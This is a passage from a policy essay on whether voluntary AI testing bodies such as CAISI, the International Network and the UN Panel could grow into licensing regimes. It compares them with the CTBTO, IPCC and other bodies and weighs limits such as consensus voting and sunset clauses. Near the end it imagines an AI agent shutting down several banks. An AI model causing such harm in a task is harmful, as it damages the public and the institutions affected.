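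The part of premise 2 about allies has better support. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint that proposed making a strengthened CAISI the government's leading institution on frontier AI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). After its own dispute, Anthropic wrote that the rules should go into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Critics are right that a small testing office can attract powerful allies who want it to do more. But these allies had nothing to do with the June decision, and closing CAISI in 2025 would not have removed the export-control law or the officials willing to use it.

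The ratchet argument, that governments keep some of the powers they take in a crisis, explains the summer's events better. Commerce gave up its formal controls after 18 days, faster than Higgs's theory might suggest. But Anthropic's promises of early access remain, and every developer now knows that the government can act overnight. Even before the controls, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) noted that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

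### Plans to make testing compulsory

Other people want to move openly from voluntary to mandatory testing. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later. Companies that joined such a scheme would know about the second stage from the start. Critics could still object that the voluntary stage makes the compulsory one easier to introduce, since developers would already have the staff and procedures.

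The most modest plan in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June. It would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026; Transformer). CAISI would keep doing what it does now, with more protection from a hostile administration. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should have further powers, so a critic might reasonably see the bill as a first step.

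An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor, but they could have ignored the auditor's advice and would not have needed a permit for their models.

The proposals under consideration in December go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from that month, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

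- The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Blocking a particular model under it would be binding control, but developers would not need approval for every release.
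- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is licensing in the full sense. In September Schiff had asked for something milder, a legal duty on companies to accept independent monitors (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

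A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

None of these is law, and the last two are very recent. But an accelerationist who fears licensing should probably worry more about Schiff's bill than about anything the UN has proposed. If Congress passed it, elected legislators would be deliberately moving from voluntary testing to binding rules, with no international body involved.

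### China's registry

Critics also point to China, where they say a register of algorithms became a system of permission. The legal texts largely support this claim. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion were allowed to launch a service first, but had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days.

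With generative AI, official review began to come before public release. In April 2023 the agency published draft rules that required a security assessment before a company offered such a service to the public. The final rules, in force from that August, left out the word "before" and called for providers of influential services to carry out an assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, companies still waited for approval before launching. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, once it had official approval. Under technical guidance from February 2024, at least 90 per cent of a model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable.

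In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the registry as a reusable tool that makes each later regulation easier to build. Volokh described the same mechanism with gun registration, and China is a real example of it in AI. However, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese regulators have been strategically lenient and have used the law partly to signal support for the industry. Requiring permission can thus coexist with fast development, which slightly weakens the accelerationist version of premise 5, though the example of a regime that censors political speech does little to recommend licensing.

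Registration in China was compulsory from the start, and the agency that ran the register could already punish companies that ignored it. The agency therefore did not have to persuade reluctant governments to give it enforcement power. The American office has never had such power.

### Tests without an export-control office

The UN Panel and the International Network have no legal power over companies, so neither could do what the Commerce Department did in June. If the Network's members asked OpenAI to delay a launch, the company would have to consider its reputation and the members' own national powers, but the Network itself could not threaten it. Conner's argument depends on an implied threat, so it does not apply to a body that cannot punish anyone.

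A member government could still base its own binding rules on a shared test, and this applies to the United States as well as to Europe's AI Office. The Commerce Department could use a Network method for measuring hacking ability to decide which models need an export licence, and other members could not stop it. American officials' rejection of global governance does not prevent this.

The June controls also suggest that, for other governments, danger to sovereignty can come from a single country as well as from international organisations. People in Kenya, Australia and every other member country lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington on which their governments had no vote.

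## Bodies that stayed limited, and the rules that kept them so

Most precedents in arguments about AI bodies are famous organisations, such as the IAEA, the World Bank and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which are famous partly because they grew. Few people write about committees that met for ten years, published guidance and closed. People who judge the odds of growth from the well-known cases will therefore overestimate them.

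### How many organisations die or stall

For decades, scholars of international organisations made a similar mistake, concluding from a few durable bodies such as NATO that such organisations almost never end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) checked this against 561 organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed, and about half of those had lasted less than twenty years. The study counted organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It classed an organisation as dead if its members had formally ended it, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had shown no activity for ten years.

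The 39 per cent figure overstates how fragile international cooperation is. Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other bodies. Governments dissolved, abandoned or let expire about 110, roughly a fifth of all the organisations counted.

In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as bodies that set standards. AI bodies are hard to place in either group because they do technical work on a subject that governments increasingly treat as a security matter.

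An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using records from 1948 to 2013. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were what Gray calls zombies. A zombie still holds meetings, but its members trade less with one another than a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies and the distance between them. This is a rough test, since trade can fall short for reasons outside the organisation's control.

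A body that makes little progress on its original job may also take on a different one. West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it never did much for trade. In 1990 it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it went on to develop a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. A reader of the 1975 treaty would not have predicted this role, but the staff did not expand into it on their own, since member governments supplied the troops.

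These counts are an imperfect guide to AI bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out informal networks without a secretariat and bodies created by other international organisations, so neither the International Network nor the UN Panel would have been counted. An organisation can also last a century without gaining power over anyone. The counts undermine the idea that international bodies are practically immortal, but they don't show how often a limited body turns into a controlling one. Long-lived bodies that stayed limited are more informative on that point.

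### A preparatory commission after thirty years

A commission in Vienna is the organisation closest in design to what supporters of the if-then stance want. The countries that had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set it up in November 1996 to build the treaty's monitoring network before the ban took effect. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of them still haven't: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

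The commission has grown a great deal. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded a provisional budget of $3.9 million for roughly the first four months, which delegates then cut. The 2026 budget is $139.3 million, more than ten times the original yearly rate before adjusting for inflation. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the commission had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gases. The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

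None of this growth has given the commission any power over a country that tests. The commission has a 33-person division for on-site inspections and chose Namibia to host a full-scale rehearsal in 2026, the first since 2014. But its inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

As a result, the commission cannot settle some of the disputes that governments designed the treaty to settle. Early in 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. He explained that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far smaller (CTBTO, 2026). The data alone could not show what had caused them. An inspection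 might have, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

Premise 2 of the critics' argument, that a body or its allies seek a larger role, holds quite well here. In CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the signatories asked the commission to follow the progress of ratification and to advise countries that requested help. The commission's annual report now lists promoting ratification as one of its two main activities, including through conferences, media outreach and a youth group. In effect, the staff campaign for the ratifications that would turn their employer into a permanent organisation with inspectors. Members have accepted this work by funding it every year, but it goes further than the 1996 wording.

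The commission's campaign has not persuaded the countries that matter most to ratify, despite thirty years, ambitious staff and a large budget. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

American politicians have made the sovereignty objection to this body too. In 2016 Senator Tom Cotton's office announced a bill to stop President Obama from bypassing Congress on the test ban. It would have restricted the commission's funding if the UN Security Council passed a resolution on the treaty. That September the Council passed one calling for the treaty's early entry into force. The following year Congress passed a law restricting American contributions except for the monitoring network (Sanders-Zakre, *Defense Bill Restricts CTBTO Funding*). Congress also declared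 that the resolution placed no obligation on the United States.

That response was fairly targeted, because the United States kept paying for the data it found useful and withheld money from the rest. But the rule that has limited the commission most is in the treaty itself, which cannot enter into force until all 44 listed countries ratify it. Governments that wanted an AI agreement to be equally hard to bring into force could write a similar list, with the United States and China on it.

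### The climate panel and the treaties around it

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research on climate change. It still does so, and has no power to limit anyone's emissions. Scientists write its reports as volunteers. It spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 (IPCC, 2026), about a twentieth of the test-ban commission's budget.

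Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Kyoto set binding emission limits for richer countries, while under Paris every country sets its own target. Governments negotiated these treaties separately from the Panel and gave the convention its own secretariat in Bonn, so the Panel stayed small even as international climate treaties and rules expanded.

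The Panel's first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to open the treaty talks, so the Panel is partly responsible for what followed. An accelerationist would care little that a different organisation ended up administering the rules. This matters more to someone with the sovereignty-first view, because each government could decide whether to join each treaty. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States was leaving both the convention and the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

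One part of the IPCC's work did become compulsory. Besides its assessments, the Panel publishes methods for calculating a country's greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules, which governments adopted in 2018, require every member to use the methods in the Panel's 2006 guidelines. This counts as hardening because the guidelines became binding without the Panel itself gaining any authority.

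The negotiators also kept some control over what they were accepting, because a newer version of the guidelines becomes compulsory only if the members of the Paris Agreement adopt it. The WTO's food safety agreement, by contrast, gives legal weight to whatever standards the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts later. In October 2025 the IPCC's members agreed on the outline of a new report on how countries should count carbon that they remove from the air or capture and store (IPCC secretariat report, 2026). Countries won't have to use that report under the Paris rules until their governments separately agree to do so.

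### Disarmament methods without a treaty

In December 2014 the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. They study how inspectors could confirm that a government has dismantled a warhead.

The problem is similar to testing an AI model without copying it. An inspector needs to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, but the owner can't reveal its design, and treaty obligations forbid nuclear powers from helping others to build one. One solution is a detector with an "information barrier", which measures the radiation from the container and displays only a pass or a fail. The partnership divided a warhead's path from deployment to the disposal of its material into 14 steps and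 worked out what inspectors could check at each. France and Germany tested some of the procedures in exercises at Jülich, in western Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

The partnership has produced methods, but no country has to let it inspect anything, and no treaty uses its procedures. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers but didn't stay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so the two countries with most of the world's warheads are further from needing these methods than they were in 2014.

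This fits the earlier toy example of verification costs, in which lower costs change the outcome only when governments are already close to wanting an agreement. But it is a weak test of the fourth route, because the nuclear powers have shown so little interest in dismantling their weapons under inspection. Governments may be more interested in the work of researchers on AI chips.

### AI bodies that narrowed or merged

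The Global Partnership on AI, the oldest of the intergovernmental AI bodies, no longer exists as a separate organisation. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The United States at first resisted, worrying that it would be bureaucratic, but was one of the fifteen founding members when it launched in June 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, supported joining, though he now attacks global AI governance. The partnership's expert groups wrote reports and ran small projects on subjects such as data and the future of work.

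In July 2024 the partnership merged into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that already hosted its secretariat. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's terms, it died by absorption after four years, though its name and expert work continue, with 44 countries taking part. The OECD is much larger and can adopt decisions that bind its members, but its AI principles are only a recommendation. If the partnership counts as a body that shrank, its members and projects should therefore also count as a small gain for the OECD.

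In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing.

This narrowed the institute's remit without weakening it, and its work is now closer to departments that can investigate and prosecute people. Narrowing might therefore reduce the risk of mission creep but slightly increase the chance of the fourth route, in which a government uses a testing body's tools for its own controls.

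The International Network followed in December 2025, when members meeting in San Diego confirmed they were dropping "safety" from its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) summarises the change as a new emphasis on developing testing and evaluation methods. Britain also became the Network's coordinator, a role the UK government describes as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. The new name probably made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

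The discussions in San Diego were modest too. Members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose, report how uncertain their results are and consider how a model behaves in different languages. They left open whether an evaluation should begin with a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm in the real world. According to AISI, some participants pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk. A network still debating this question is some way from deciding which models are too dangerous to release. But a regulator may find it easier to cite a body that only measures, because its guidance looks politically neutral.

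This hardly counts as restraint, which would mean that the members or staff had a real chance of more power and turned it down. The closest they came to such a chance was the September 2026 Call, and the weaker Paris declaration that followed looks more like disagreement between governments than restraint. The Network has no secretariat or budget of its own, and the Global Partnership stopped being a separate body before it had acquired much of either.

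The AI bodies have stayed limited so far mostly because they are weak, but their record is too short to rule out anything except very rapid growth. The FATF was about eleven years old when it published its first blacklist, and the IAEA was almost thirteen when the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its role. The Network is two years old, and the UN Panel's experts have been in office for less than ten months.

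### Six limits against four routes

Governments that want to keep an AI body limited usually choose one of six rules. The table rates how effective each rule would be against the four routes to control if members followed it.

| Limit | Mission creep | Hardening | Deliberate upgrade | A government using the body's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus voting | Stops formal steps but not informal ones | Can keep a standard from publication, but has no effect afterwards | Any member can block it | No effect |
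| Advisory-only mandate | Stops staff from giving orders | No effect | Members can change the mandate | No effect |
| Sunset clause | Forces members to look at what the body has become | Standards outlive the body | Creates a regular occasion for one | No effect |
| Budgets that members renew | Strong, if a large payer objects | No effect on standards already published | Weak, since members who want more will pay more | Can slow the development of new tools |
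| Staff on loan | Removes much of the motive | No effect | Little effect | May help it, as staff take methods home |
| Ban on licensing | Stops that one step | No effect on other regulators | Members must repeal it first | No effect |

The limits in the table mostly protect against mission creep and deliberate upgrades, because the other two routes don't require the body to gain any power. Some of the limits have held up much better in practice than others.

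### Voting rules and advisory mandates

Consensus has held where members apply it strictly, as the Network does for its joint guidance. But organisations often say they decide by consensus while allowing a vote if it fails. When the test-ban commission's members can't agree, the chair must wait 24 hours and try again, after which two-thirds of those voting can decide. Codex members also prefer consensus, yet they adopted the ractopamine limit by a margin of two votes. A government that relies on consensus for protection should check whether the rules allow a vote when members can't agree.

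Consensus protects only members. The FATF decides by consensus, but the countries on its first blacklist were not members and had no say in being listed. Consensus also makes an expanded mandate harder to reverse, because one government that favors the expansion can block its repeal unless the mandate has an end date.

The need for consensus can delay the IPCC's work and make it less useful. The IPCC ended its March 2026 session in Bangkok without settling the dates of its next major reports. Its chair, Jim Skea, acknowledged that this uncertainty makes the work harder for scientists who volunteer hundreds of hours (Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*). A similar delay would hurt an AI body more, because a new model can be out of date within months. The UN Panel on AI avoids such delays because governments don't approve its findings, but this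 also means they can't check its wording.

Advisory-only mandates have a good record of keeping bodies from giving orders themselves. The IPCC has kept within its mandate for 38 years, and governments can still ignore WHO's travel recommendations. But the IPCC's methods and the Codex standards became more binding without any change to either body's mandate.

The Paris Agreement suggests that a better defence against hardening is to require any law or treaty that cites a standard to refer to a fixed edition. Later changes then have no force until legislators or member governments accept them. European lawmakers could cite the Network's testing methods this way. The drawback is that a fixed edition becomes outdated, and a company could end up following a testing method that the Network has already abandoned.

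An advisory mandate is a minor handicap for a body while people trust its findings. It is a bigger one when governments disagree about the facts and someone needs the right to inspect. Without that right, Floyd had to leave the 2020 accusation against China unresolved. An AI network without access rights would be in the same position if one government accused another of secretly training a forbidden model.

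### End dates and budgets

Only four of the 218 defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's first study ended because their founding treaties expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which closed in 2002 after fifty years, when the European Community took over its remaining work. Most founding treaties have no end date, so the low number doesn't prove that sunset clauses fail. But the temporary bodies discussed in earlier sections give little reason for confidence that such clauses will hold. The FATF's members renewed its mandate repeatedly and then made it open-ended, and the International AI Safety Report has continued past its original two instalments.

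The test-ban commission closes at the end of the first conference of the treaty's members, which can't meet until the treaty takes effect. The governments that refuse to ratify the treaty are therefore prolonging the temporary commission. An AI body whose mandate ran "until a permanent agreement enters into force" could last just as long.

A sunset clause limits a body more when renewal needs every member's consent, because any one government can then let the body lapse. A government could also threaten to do so to win tighter limits. The drawback is uncertainty for staff and long projects. Monitoring stations take years to build, and experienced model evaluators can easily find other jobs. This is much less of a problem for a body that writes an annual report, so a sunset clause would suit the UN Panel better than an organisation that runs equipment.

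Control of the budget has probably restrained more bodies than any clause about their powers. Members of the test-ban commission agreed by consensus to freeze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, despite "widely disparate views", according to *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025). By the end of 2025 members had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from roughly 94 per cent a year earlier.

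The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, which makes it more vulnerable. Its cash reserves fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million Swiss francs during 2025. In mid-2026 one of its officials said the panel had received only 19 per cent of its budget for the year, which she called a serious concern for its current round of reports (as quoted by PINA, a Pacific news service). Skea was less worried and thought the panel should have enough money to finish those reports by 2029 except in the worst cases.

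A funding cut is also a blunt way to limit a body. The IPCC had not exceeded its mandate, yet the shortage threatens the assessments it is mandated to produce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* warned that if the United States restricted its funding for the test-ban commission, other countries might restrict theirs too or withhold data from stations on their territory. The commission says it has postponed replacing major equipment for as long as it can, and that some stations are nearing the end of their useful lives.

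A government that stops paying may also lose influence. Under the 1996 resolution, a signatory that hasn't paid in full within 365 days of the bill normally loses its vote. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reports that the American absence from the IPCC's Bangkok meeting showed where European countries and China could play bigger roles. Anyone in Washington who fears authoritarian influence over AI bodies should consider that before recommending that the US withhold money from the UN Panel. The Panel could also replace missing government money with private gifts, as it has already begun to do, and members have less control over a donor's money than over their own.

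### Borrowed staff and bans on licensing

The International Network relies entirely on staff on loan, who keep their jobs, pensions and promotion prospects at home. Many of the UN Panel's secretariat staff came from other parts of the UN system, so they belong to the wider organisation even though they may not depend on the Panel. The test-ban commission hires its own staff on fixed-term contracts, normally limited to seven years, which also reduces their dependence on the commission, but less than a loan would.

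Fixed terms for staff remove much of the motive for empire-building that premise 1 describes, but there is no good test of how well they work, because the small, young bodies that use them would probably have stayed small anyway. The commission's fixed terms have not stopped its staff from campaigning for the treaty, perhaps because people who apply to work there already believe in it.

The drawbacks of borrowing staff are better documented. Gray found that trade organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and let them carry out policy without constant interference. Borrowed staff leave just as they become useful, and their own governments can recall them. Rich countries can also spare more people, so a network that relies on borrowed staff may mostly reflect the views of two or three large institutes. Kenya's officials, for example, have less chance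 of shaping a testing method if they can't send anyone to help write it.

A weak body may still recover. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that an organisation which keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and its members' habits of coordination until politics change. Supporters of the if-then stance would see this as a reason to keep the Network going through unfriendly administrations, but someone worried about later growth might see it as a reason to close the Network while it is weak.

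An explicit ban on licensing is the most direct of the six limits and the least tested internationally. Founding texts tend to use milder wording. The FATF's mandate creates no legal rights or obligations, and the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for "non-prescriptive" reports. The American executive order of June 2026 has the clearest wording, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement under another law. Banning one body from licensing does not affect other bodies that already have the power to require licences.

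International bodies are easier to bind in this way than the US government, because they have no older laws from which to draw authority. If the Network's members declared that it could not approve or refuse the release of a model, its ordinary work on testing methods would barely change. But in an emergency, governments that wanted a licensing body would first have to repeal the ban or set up a separate body. People who hold the if-then stance could accept this delay, since they want such a decision to be open and deliberate.

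Governments may be more likely to create a new body than to expand a limited one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that they often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. On climate, they left the IPCC's role unchanged and negotiated separate treaties. So although a ban in the Network's founding text would reassure people who distrust the Network, it would not stop the same ten governments from founding a new licensing agency.

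## The costs of not preparing

The case for governments refusing these bodies depends on premise 5, that control would do more harm than the risks it addresses. It also depends on a premise that critics rarely state, that there would be no control without preparatory bodies. Even if a global licensing authority would be a disaster, opposing the International Network could be a mistake if national governments would otherwise impose something worse.

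### The harm a global licence could do

Licensing tends to favour large companies, because an application costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. To use invented numbers, if approval cost $20 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on an application, while a start-up that had raised $40 million would spend half its money. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive but still recommends a dedicated regulator to enforce standards for AI. This objection therefore doesn't rule out other binding rules.

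If a worldwide authority could enforce a global licence, a start-up that it turned down would also have no other country to move to. Thierer observes that innovators can move to whichever country treats them best, and he gives this as a reason why control would fail.

Thierer's argument about surveillance mainly replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that the world might need extensive monitoring to stop people from causing catastrophes with new technology. Thierer says the same basic science produces harmful and useful robots, so officials could not watch only the harmful work. They would have to monitor scientists continuously, and researchers who feared losing trade secrets might drop useful projects. He quotes another writer's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk".

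McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, add that inspectors checking a treaty would probably need deep access to companies' models, datasets and code. They expect governments and companies to refuse. If so, the treaty would fail, but inspectors would not get that intrusive access either.

McBride and Thierer also think a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their promises. In an earlier study, Thierer gives the example of the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. On this view, an American government that accepted limits on AI would hand its lead to China. McBride and Thierer also fear that negotiations would give authoritarian governments a place to work together to weaken international norms. They say Russia and China have already done this with rules for the internet.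 A Lawfare article raises a similar concern about free expression and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan.

Thierer points out that China and Russia can each veto action by the UN Security Council. A veto there would limit control over AI, because it would block new restrictions. But if China had a veto in an authority that had to approve every model before release, it could hold back an American company indefinitely. Critics who worry about authoritarian influence therefore have reason to check whether a proposed body would allow or forbid a release when its members disagree.

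Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the data-analytics company Palantir, makes the most extreme argument about permanence. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a future world ruler who wins support by promising peace and safety. In Thiel's account, AI safety researchers are unwittingly building what this ruler would need, including worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025) quotes him as saying that people who discuss existential risks should also consider "the one-world totalitarian state".

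Without the theology, the argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A country that regulates AI badly can see its neighbours doing better and change course, but a single world authority would have no other governments to compare itself with. A later ruler could take over institutions that well-meaning people had built, so the argument doesn't require anyone at the UN to be ambitious. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's villain closely resembles the people who would regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason to be suspicious of Thiel's motives, but it doesn't refute his argument.

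### What treaty advocates concede

Some people who want a treaty accept part of this case. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would ban the largest training runs, say that governments could misuse its centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They also expect their plan to sacrifice some beneficial AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information.

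The draft's details make the concession more serious. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, which would affect many universities and small companies. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, so China's government would have a say over American AI from the start.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking. If the company could control it, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. An agreement would give governments time to prevent this, and narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

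This reply will persuade only people who think someone might soon build superintelligence. To anyone else, the draft treaty adds surveillance the world didn't need. The reply also defends an immediate halt, which the if-then stance does not call for. A person could consistently reject the treaty because of these risks and still support shared research on testing.

### Control without an international body

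Thierer's study contains good evidence that blocking international bodies doesn't necessarily keep AI free. When governments can't agree, he expects some to act alone or in small groups. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. He thinks it could become a template for sabotaging hostile states' AI projects, and he warns that such attacks could escalate. He also worries that overly broad export controls on AI will push researchers and companies abroad.

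The United States also acted alone when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Even Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base a policy on this expectation. They share much of Thierer's scepticism about regulators. They say excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But they argue that no government will leave a technology with major military uses entirely alone. If some oversight is coming anyway, it is in AI companies' interest for that oversight to be competent.

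Governments need time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to share information and write flexible legal powers. An unprepared government might regulate late and harshly, or harm industry without protecting anyone. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend starting now with measures that cost companies little, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and better testing. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They oppose strict licensing for now and think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy.

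Most of their recommendations concern national governments. Internationally, they want close allies to share information about what models can do, as the British and American testing institutes have done. Their argument therefore supports the Network more directly than the UN Panel, and gives little support to a new institution with inspectors.

### How laws made in a crisis turn out

The fullest historical evidence on hurried regulation comes from American finance. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano examines the laws that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the banking crisis of 2008. In both cases Congress acted before anyone properly understood what had gone wrong. Legislators who want to be re-elected can't be seen to do nothing, so they turn to existing proposals, many of which campaigners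 designed for other problems.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and required companies to have independent audit committees. Campaigners had wanted such rules for years, although Romano finds little research showing that they prevented bad audits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was 848 pages long and required regulators to write 400 rules. A year later, regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

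Congress is also slow to fix such laws. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley, and 66 years to repeal its 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking. *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2024) restates the pattern as a ratchet in which Congress adds each new law on top of the old ones.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) discusses a rival explanation from Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber, who attribute financial laws to lasting coalitions of interest groups, such as large banks and community activists. If they are right, a crisis may affect the timing of a law more than its content. Romano also chose laws she considers mostly misguided, and all her evidence concerns finance.

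Romano's work supports the claim that governments act after a crisis whether or not they are ready, but gives weaker support to the claim that preparation would make them act well. The Basel Committee's banking experts had years to write their second accord, which relied on banks' own estimates of risk, and those estimates failed badly in 2008. American securities regulators spent more than a decade on a rule about how shareholders nominate directors, but a court struck it down because they had not properly analysed its costs and benefits. Romano thinks the main problem is that markets change faster than anyone's knowledge of them, and AI changes even faster than markets do.

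Drug regulation is a more encouraging case. In 1937 a company sold an "elixir" of an early antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 Americans died. The law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one, with an added requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey later used that law to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

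### When prepared tools do harm

The thalidomide scandal also gives critics one of their better examples. When it became news in 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning on drug prices for more than two years. That October, Congress passed a version of his bill that dropped most of the price measures but required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to obtain the FDA's positive approval. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the existing law on safety had been strong enough for Kelsey to block it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, and many doctors think the proof of effectiveness was worth having. But the scandal helped to pass a bill already drafted to address a different problem, and the bill's licensing rules are still in force.

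A preparatory AI body would keep ideas of this kind ready for use. Suppose the Network had developed a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and an AI agent then shut down several banks. Ministers who needed to announce something quickly might make the biological test compulsory because it was ready, even though it wouldn't address what happened to the banks.

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that if governments give regulators powers, the regulators may start to imagine problems that call for using them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of the paper's proposals would be hard to abuse. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could use these to punish its opponents.

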